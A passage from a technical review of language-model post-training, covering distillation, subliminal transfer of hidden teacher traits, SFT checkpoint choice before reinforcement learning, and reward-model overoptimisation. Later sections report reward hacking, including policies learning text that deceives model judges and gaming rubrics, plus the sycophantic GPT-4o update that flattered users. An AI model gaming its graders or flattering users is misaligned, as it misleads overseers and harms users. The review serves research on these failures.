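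Mismatched tokens also distort scores elsewhere. If the two models split the same text differently, the teacher penalises the student for how it split the text, even when the text itself is correct. In Fu and colleagues' main mathematics experiment, excluding problematic special tokens raised the student's average from 36.4 to 40.7. Their more elaborate remedy, which compares the two models over the teacher's most probable tokens instead of the one the student sampled, reached 41.7, compared with the teacher's 56.0.

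A stronger teacher does not guarantee that the student will improve. Hong and colleagues' students improved considerably under teachers trained with reinforcement learning, but hardly at all under larger DeepSeek models with higher test scores. They link the stalled runs to how much the student's parameters can respond to the teacher's corrections and whether the resulting updates reinforce or cancel one another. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for success, that the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and that the teacher has abilities the student has not already encountered in training.

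The choice of prompts also affects how well distillation works. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on problems the students were failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the KL divergence kept dropping. The same procedure gained 4.6 points when failures did not dominate the training problems.

Better starting text seems to be the most dependable remedy. When Cui and colleagues ignored responses that hit the length limit, the looping student recovered, and its average score on four tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from an SFT checkpoint avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%, though that student also started out stronger.

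### What the student inherits

A student trained on a teacher's text picks up its wrong answers, habits and style. Style can transfer more readily than ability. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites evidence that a student can closely imitate a teacher's answers without the competence behind them. How much style transfers depends on the form of distillation. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all of their students switched to Spanish, except those trained with reverse KL on text they generated themselves, which mostly kept to English. They suggest that the teacher still found English continuations plausible after an English beginning, and reverse KL lets a student keep producing those.

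A student model can acquire some of a teacher's traits from text that shows no sign of them, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and named subliminal learning. They told a teacher in its system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student from the same base model on the rest, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls far more often than it had before fine-tuning. The effect was mostly absent when the teacher and student came from different models.

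Their theory explains why a shared starting point should matter. Suppose the student has parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + v, with v small. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJv. The dot product of that step with v is a positive multiple of ‖Jv‖², which cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on numbers never moves the student away from the teacher's other changes. The argument fits a fine-tuned teacher best, because a prompted teacher has the same parameters as the student. Cloud and colleagues used both kinds, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes.

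Replications have found that the effect is real but inconsistent. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. It also varied with context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the system prompt from its training, and in 13% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many directions each weight matrix can change in. In their runs, transfer was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

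Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer declined steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. Penalising the size of the update also strengthened transfer, as did using more distinct examples, though full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them. Because they chose the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly, these figures are closer to the maximum for each setting than to the result of a typical run.

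The dependence on a shared starting model now looks like a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia students on number sequences and counted those that had a stronger preference than every control student.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those, in points |
|---|---|---|
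| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Part of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. Sequences that kept only these frequencies, with the numbers in random order, preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

With on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when the teacher and student shared a starting model. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities can include the word "bear" at positions where the text never mentions one. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. Filtering the training text would not have reduced it, because the text already contained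 no animal names.

The traits in these experiments are mostly single words. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the statement that AI is superior to humans.

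## Why the best-scoring checkpoint can be the wrong one to continue from

Suppose a developer must choose between two fine-tuned checkpoints for reinforcement learning with an answer checker. Checkpoint P always solves 60% of the training prompts and never solves the rest. Checkpoint Q solves each prompt 40% of the time. P has the higher accuracy, but GRPO learns only from groups of responses that earn different rewards, and P never produces such a group. If a model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of g samples is all right or all wrong with probability pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ. For Q with eight samples, that is 0.4⁸ + 0.6⁸, or about 2%.

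| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one sample (pass@1) | 60% | 40% |
| Pass@8 | 60% | 98% |
| Groups of eight with mixed rewards | 0% | 98% |
| Accuracy of the best policy under a KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 60% | 83% |

The last row uses the formula from the section on reinforcement learning, with each checkpoint as its own reference model. As β shrinks, the best policy starting from Q approaches 100%. The best policy starting from P stays at 60%, because the formula multiplies each response's starting probability and P gives some responses a probability of zero.

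Real checkpoints lie between these extremes. Training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, so P might still learn some of the missing solutions. But pass@1 is the average of p over the prompts, while the variation in reward that GRPO needs depends on the average of p(1 − p). A checkpoint can score high on one of these averages and low on the other.

### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

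Developers usually continue training from the SFT checkpoint with the best scores. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, and evaluated them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one setting with Llama 3 8B, scores after SFT explained 43% of the variance in scores after GRPO.

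That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, so the SFT score does help predict the result after reinforcement learning. But some ways of raising the SFT score made the final result worse. Eight passes over the same examples produced a higher SFT score than two passes, but a worse final result. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score quickly, but the final result was well below that from training on randomly chosen solutions.

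Two other measurements, pass@64 and the loss on held-out demonstrations, ranked the checkpoints better. The held-out loss eventually rises when a model trains on the same data for too long. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the actual result, for checkpoints that differed in the number of examples and passes over the data.

| Predictor | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
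|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 after SFT | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

For choosing between SFT datasets, pass@64 had a rank correlation of 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with about 0.70 for pass@1. Held-out loss doesn't help with that choice because each dataset has its own held-out examples.

Two models with the same loss can also differ in coverage. Suppose there are two prompts, each with one right response. Model U gives the right response a probability of 0.10 on both prompts, while model V gives it 0.50 on one and 0.02 on the other. Both have an average cross-entropy of 2.30, because 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.50 × 0.02. V has the higher pass@1, 26% to U's 10%, but with 16 samples per prompt U solves 81% of prompts on average and V only 64%. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites related theoretical work by Chen and colleagues, in which coverage,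 and not cross-entropy alone, affects how well later procedures recover good outputs.

Kang and colleagues' predictors have known exceptions. Their own Qwen3 4B models ended up at about the same level however many SFT examples they were trained on, and extra passes over the data made the final result worse. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models trained with different versions of the SFT loss and then with identical reinforcement learning. The models' ranking changed considerably after reinforcement learning, and pass@k at large k did not always predict the new ranking. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version that scored best after SFT scored worst after reinforcement learning.

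One proposed explanation for why the best-scoring checkpoint can be the wrong one to continue from is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses text written by another model, while reinforcement learning uses text the model writes itself. The proposed remedy weights each token's loss during SFT by the model's probability of writing the rest of the demonstration, divided by the demonstrator's probability of writing it. If those probabilities are 3.6% and 72%, the token gets a weight of 0.05. In the most favourable case, Qwen3-1.7B solved 38.3% of a set of logic puzzles when reinforcement learning followed the weighted SFT, compared with 13.1% when it followed ordinary SFT.

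Large differences before reinforcement learning can also shrink or reverse. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026), one of five methods scored 27.5 before reinforcement learning, while the others scored 46 to 49, but it finished highest with 61.1. In *PRIOR* (2026), three SFT checkpoints that could call image tools scored 59, 47 and 43 on visual questions before reinforcement learning and between 66 and 68 after it. With the tools switched off, the same checkpoints had scored 60, 62 and 64 before reinforcement learning, so most of the original gap came from poor tool use, which reinforcement learning corrected.

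Predicting which individual problems will improve is harder. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), the best signal from the base model had a correlation of 0.36 with the gains on one base model and 0.17 on another. The gains of a checkpoint from a different family of training runs were better predictors, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. Some of that advantage came from using the same base-model samples to calculate both the predictor and the gains being predicted. With separate samples, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28 for the checkpoint's gains, and to 0.28 and 0.16 for the base-model signal.

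### How long to fine-tune first

If long SFT makes a model's responses too uniform, one remedy is to stop sooner. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that a model can drift too far from the base model's distribution before ordinary overfitting sets in. In their experiments on mathematics, the checkpoints with the most varied output led to better final results than those with the best scores. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far SFT moves the model. Models trained this way kept more varied output, improved slowly at the start of reinforcement learning, then overtook models trained with standard SFT.

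Entropy, a common measure of variety, is the average of −ln p over the possible outcomes, so it is zero when the model always does the same thing. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) proposes treating a checkpoint as high-risk if its entropy is below 0.18 nats. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1 and 5.8 passes over 5,000 programming problems, then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, with three random seeds. They measured entropy on only the first token of the response.

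| SFT passes | Entropy | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 came last with every seed. The contrast between checkpoints is weaker in the last two columns, which use 128 samples per problem instead of 20. There, GRPO lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints, and the final results differ by 9 points instead of 33. The best final result came from the checkpoint with 1.9 passes, which the entropy threshold flags as high-risk. Aphale and Liu say that the exact threshold applies only to this model, but they claim the ordering holds generally.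 The ordering did not carry over to DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where all four checkpoints improved slightly.

Aphale and Liu explain the failures with the formula for how often a group contains both right and wrong answers. If p, the chance of a right answer, is below 8.3%, more than half of all groups of eight carry no signal. In one run, the checkpoint with 5.8 passes fell to 2% by step 200, which means 85% of groups carry no signal. However, the formula applies to a single prompt, and they used an average over prompts. The starting average of 18.7% gives 19% of groups without a signal, but that checkpoint's pass@10 of 70% means that at least 30% of groups of eight on the test problems would be entirely wrong. A missing signal is also a better explanation for a model that stops improving than for one that falls from 18.7% to 2%. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and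 weight decay did the damage, but they did not test this.

Entropy is at best an indirect measure of how much GRPO can learn from a model's responses, which depends on rewards differing within a group. A model that answers "17 × 24" with a worked solution half the time and a bare "408" the other half has an entropy of 0.69 over its responses, but both answers are correct, so all the responses in a group get the same reward. A model that splits evenly between "408" and "418" has the same entropy, and 99% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. Aphale and Liu saw something similar when they raised entropy artificially with label smoothing, which trains the model to give every token in the vocabulary a little probability. Pass@1 before GRPO rose to 60%, the highest in the study, but peak pass@10 fell to 21%, the lowest.

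Too little SFT can also make later reinforcement learning unstable. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model was stable after 8 passes of SFT but collapsed after 1 pass and after 16, even though the 16-pass checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the 8-pass one. The right amount of SFT may also depend on which stage comes next. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which studies finding security flaws in code, reports that GRPO's gains shrank with more SFT and eventually turned negative, while preference optimisation kept benefiting from a stronger SFT model.

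A tiny amount of SFT before RL is sometimes enough. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on GSM8K with GRPO. Pass@2 reached 35.0% without any SFT and 69.3% when they first fine-tuned the model on eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Fine-tuning first on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions gave 60.7%.

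The eight examples taught the model where to put its reasoning and answer, which mattered because the grader accepted only answers in an exact format. The model without SFT reached 80.1% at pass@32, less than 10 points behind the others, so it could often solve the problems but did not reliably answer in the required form. The wrong sums are unlikely to have helped. Eight examples with correct sums gave 60.9%, but at most other dataset sizes the correct and incorrect versions had similar final scores.

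Misra and colleagues also corrupted the full GSM8K solutions in 360 ways. As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, while accuracy after GRPO stayed at about 60%. They report almost no correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO, but the final scores were so close together that there was little variation to predict. All these results come from one small model on school mathematics, where the base model already had much of the ability needed.

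### Does reinforcement learning extend ability or sharpen it?

If reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing solutions more frequent, the starting checkpoint limits the result. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the methods then in use did only this. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 samples.

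The same thing would happen if training turned checkpoint Q into checkpoint P. Accuracy with one sample would rise from 40% to 60%, but Q would be ahead with two samples, at 64%, and would stay ahead with more. Yue and colleagues call this a narrowing of the model's reasoning, and others call it sharpening. In one of their runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

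With enough samples, a model can also reach a right answer by luck, which could overstate the base model's ability. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still fell behind, so lower entropy was not the whole cause. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that models trained with PPO and GRPO scored below the base model at pass@256.

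The stronger claim, that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model, has less support. It rests partly on the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would change the result.

Critics have mostly answered with tasks the starting model could not do. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned functions such as f and g separately, without examples of the composition f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught them to compose the functions, and the skill transferred to new settings.

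Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that both sides are right about different tasks. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic word problems. A program built each problem from a graph of arithmetic operations, so they knew what the model had seen and could check every step of its solutions. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to problems from one of four ranges of operation counts.

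On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every version of GRPO raised pass@1 but none raised pass@128, so the training only sharpened the model. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the starting model had scored close to zero. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably give such gains, because the model had little left to learn from the easy ones and almost never earned a reward on the hard ones.

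They also varied how much the model saw of a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, during pretraining. Pretraining included only the simplest problems from that setting, with two operations each, while GRPO used both settings equally. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, GRPO failed to transfer the model's skills to the new setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. With 10 billion tokens of pretraining, 1% is about 100 million tokens, so even this small share gives the model a fair amount of practice at such a simple skill.

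A third experiment divided a fixed amount of compute between GRPO and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and GRPO, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Combining the two beat GRPO alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, where giving most of the compute to GRPO worked best. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, mid-training followed by a little GRPO gave the best pass@1.

Experiments on models this small, trained on a single kind of problem, can establish cause and effect, which experiments on commercial models cannot. They disprove the general claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, since one algorithm produced sharpening or new ability depending on the data. They don't show where the thresholds lie for a large model, because web text has no count of operations, and a skill that is rare in one setting may be common in another that the developers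 never thought to measure. An ability also counted as "new" if it was absent from 128 of the starting model's samples, so it might have appeared in a larger sample.

In Qu's experiments with three small models, some checkpoints could reliably carry out every step of a task but still gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. For example, a model might know 17 × 20, 17 × 4 and how to add, but always answer "418" when asked for 17 × 24. After a modest amount of training on complete solutions, reinforcement learning produced large gains. Qu therefore recommends measuring both the separate skills and the frequency of complete solutions before choosing a method. A model that has the skills but rarely produces complete solutions needs examples of how to combine those skills, while one that lacks them needs more mid-training, SFT or distillation.

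### Reinforcement learning on early pretraining checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues suspect that SFT causes the sharpening. They saved checkpoints while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, then applied GRPO to each, either directly or after SFT. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens on, it matched SFT followed by GRPO.

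Direct GRPO also raised pass@32. In the standard order, SFT raised pass@32 considerably and GRPO then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve when applied to a base model, and sharpens the model only when applied after SFT. But from 10 billion tokens on, both routes ended with about the same pass@32, so whether the last stage appears to expand or to sharpen depends largely on how much the previous stage had already added. Bansal and colleagues also tested only up to 32 samples, while Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds to overtake the RL-trained models, so the two results are compatible. Yue and colleagues also found sharpening in mathematics experiments that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, so SFT cannot be the only cause.

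Two further details limit how much the early results show. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the reported figures leave out the runs with random seeds that failed to improve. The pretraining data were also 20% mathematics, far more than in ordinary web text. On harder competition problems, direct GRPO did less well than SFT until the team added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to pretraining. This increased the gain from GRPO much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

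### Earlier training data that outsiders cannot see

If pretraining data have such a large effect, researchers who experiment on a model with undisclosed data can credit reinforcement learning with something the model had already learned. The best-known example is *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues. They rewarded answers from Qwen mathematics models at random, and the models' test scores still rose.

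A random reward contains no information about mathematics. Every response has the same expected reward, so its expected advantage is zero, and a plain policy gradient would not change the model on average. Any consistent improvement has to come from the way other parts of the algorithm, such as the limit on how far a token's probability can move, affect the model's existing habits. If one of those habits tends to accompany correct answers, making it more frequent raises the score.

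Contamination is one possible reason later training raised Qwen models' scores so much. If test problems were in the pretraining data, a model could recall their answers, and almost any training that made its output more consistent might raise the score. Kang and colleagues warn that many published findings rest on models with reported contamination. Alternatively, Qwen may have seen a great deal of worked mathematics but not the test problems themselves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue favour this kind of explanation for why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning so much better than Llama models. They cite experiments in which Llama models came close to Qwen's results after mid-training on structured reasoning. Testing on newly written problems could help distinguish the two explanations, because models could not rely on recalled answers.

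Contamination would also affect the dispute over sharpening, because a memorised answer that appears once in 200 attempts raises the base model's pass@256 and makes reinforcement learning seem to have added nothing. Most of the models Yue and colleagues tested came from the Qwen family, but they found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, so contamination in Qwen alone cannot explain it.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

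As with SFT checkpoints, the pretraining checkpoint that scores best may not be the best one to continue from. Jacob Springer and colleagues argued in 2025 that pretraining can go on for so long that the model does worse after fine-tuning, even though the base model keeps improving. They called this catastrophic overtraining. In one of their examples, a later checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model did worse on standard benchmarks after instruction tuning than an earlier one.

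Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the model more sensitive to changes in its parameters, so the same fine-tuning does more damage to what it has learned. In the bound on forgetting from the section on pretraining and mid-training, this would correspond to a larger L_P, the constant that limits the curvature of the pretraining loss. Doubling L_P doubles the bound's second term, even if fine-tuning has no more task loss to remove than before.

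Bansal and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least for reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before GRPO generally also had a higher pass@k after it, and later checkpoints showed no sign of being harder to train. But their pretraining stopped at 50 billion tokens, while Springer and colleagues' claim concerns runs of trillions. The cause is also hard to isolate because, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments on when to add specialised data, a later checkpoint has both been trained on more text and reached a lower learning rate. Separating the two effects would require pretraining runs of different lengths, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

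## Optimising against a reward model trained on earlier outputs

A training stage can reuse a reward model from an earlier stage, as well as a checkpoint. Developers fit the reward model to raters' comparisons of responses from one checkpoint, then train a policy against that reward model. As the policy changes, it writes responses unlike any that the raters compared, and the reward model must extrapolate from the earlier comparisons. Reward overoptimisation begins when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality it is meant to measure.

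In the running example, suppose the mid-trained model sometimes writes a fifth response, E, a page of confident working that ends in 418. E appears once in 1,000 samples, so even if raters saw nine responses to this prompt, the chance that E was among them is below 1%. Raters liked worked solutions, so the reward model gives E a score of 5, well above A's 2.89. The table shows how the best policy under a KL penalty changes as the penalty weakens.

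| β | KL from the starting model | Average score | Probability of E | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 1.69 | 0.1% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.46 | 1.8% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.14 | 17% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 6.31 | 4.87 | 94% | 6% |

At first, probability moves mostly to A, and accuracy rises. Once A dominates, only E can raise the score much further. A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

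Scoring errors can also be small and scattered. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, so selecting for high scores favours high values of all three. If there is no bias, and quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 responses scores about 4.6 above average, but only half of that is quality. Because a higher score still means higher expected quality, this kind of noise exaggerates the improvement but does not reverse it, which would require something like E.

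### How quality changes with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

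best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. After fitting the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 samples, they used it to predict results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely beat chance.

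*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

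√min(ln M, K)

The ln M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. In their model, the most they could learn from the data is which of those responses is best, and the best of n normally distributed values lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, as they did, therefore multiplies √ln M by only 1.4. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted equally well for the smallest proxy. It also implies that the distance a policy can safely move grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as many comparisons allow roughly 6 more nats. Their experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, with a gold model as rater, so the rule remains untested on trained policies and human preferences.

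### Penalties, fresh comparisons and ensembles

A KL penalty takes fewer resources than other remedies because it needs only a frozen copy of the starting policy. It limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Too strong a penalty also prevents possible gains. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied β, which sets the penalty's strength, in a form of DPO that uses fresh samples from the current policy. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak Elo rating, as scored by the gold judge, from under 400 to over 1,100.

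Collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, as Meta did in rounds for Llama 2, directly addresses the problem of outdated reward model training data. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same distance into k rounds would add b d ln k to the gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with very small models and a gold model as rater. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at large KL divergences, though gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but training the reward model then takes more compute every round, in addition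 to the raters' time. Restarting each round from the SFT checkpoint was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised. The prediction leaves this out because it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

Ensembles average the scores of several reward models. In the noise example, four models with independent errors would raise the share of the selected response's excess score that reflects quality from 50% to 80%. If half of the error variance were common to all the models, the share would reach only 62%, and adding more models could never raise it above 67%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles are more robust when their members come from different pretraining runs, but that some failures affect every member. Wolf and colleagues averaged reward models from successive rounds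 and found no significant gain over using the latest one, although combining models helped more when they were larger. Every member also has to score every response, so grading takes more compute with each model added.

### Graders that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its labels, and then trained policies against those judges. When the Qwen3 judges scored responses without first writing out their reasoning, policies earned near-perfect scores from them in training, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Using judges with up to 14 billion parameters only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

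Gold scores kept rising for policies trained with judges that reasoned first. But when the team read the responses, they found that these policies had learned to write text that deceives language-model judges. One 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge. The gold judge shared the smaller judges' weakness, so its score no longer measured quality. Every experiment that uses a gold model carries the same risk, because the method detects only errors that the gold model does not share.

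Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in creative writing. Policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight settings, even though judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. Training with an earlier checkpoint of a reasoning judge, which had 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than training with a later checkpoint, which had 82.3%.

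Two differences may explain the conflict. First, Liu and colleagues' successful judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning before reinforcement learning. Judges trained only with reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were, led to the same decline as judges that did not reason. Second, the better judges in each study worked the way its gold judge did, by reasoning in Liu and colleagues' study and by answering immediately in Raychev and colleagues', so some of their advantage may come from that resemblance. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare policies trained by the two kinds of judge, those trained by immediate-answer judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute, and Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy.

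### Written rubrics

A rubric lists criteria for a response to a particular prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of those criteria that the grader marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures where the grader misapplies the rubric from failures where the rubric omits something important.

To measure the first, they took the criteria that the grader had newly credited a policy with meeting and calculated the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors included giving full credit when a response met only part of a criterion.

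The better grader did not solve the second problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. After training, responses were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% rewarded correctness or penalised unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence that this imbalance made the responses worse is correlational.

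One proposed remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to remove random criteria at each training step so that the policy is never scored against quite the same rubric twice. Another, from *RubricArmor* (2026), is to repair faulty rubrics before reinforcement learning starts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal,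 which had been limiting sycophancy.

A reward signal can lose influence without changing if its weight falls relative to other signals. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the two signals are weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.7, but if they are weighted 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.

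OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small group of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs-up ratings and preferences, much the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal its bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

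### When DPO makes the preferred response less likely

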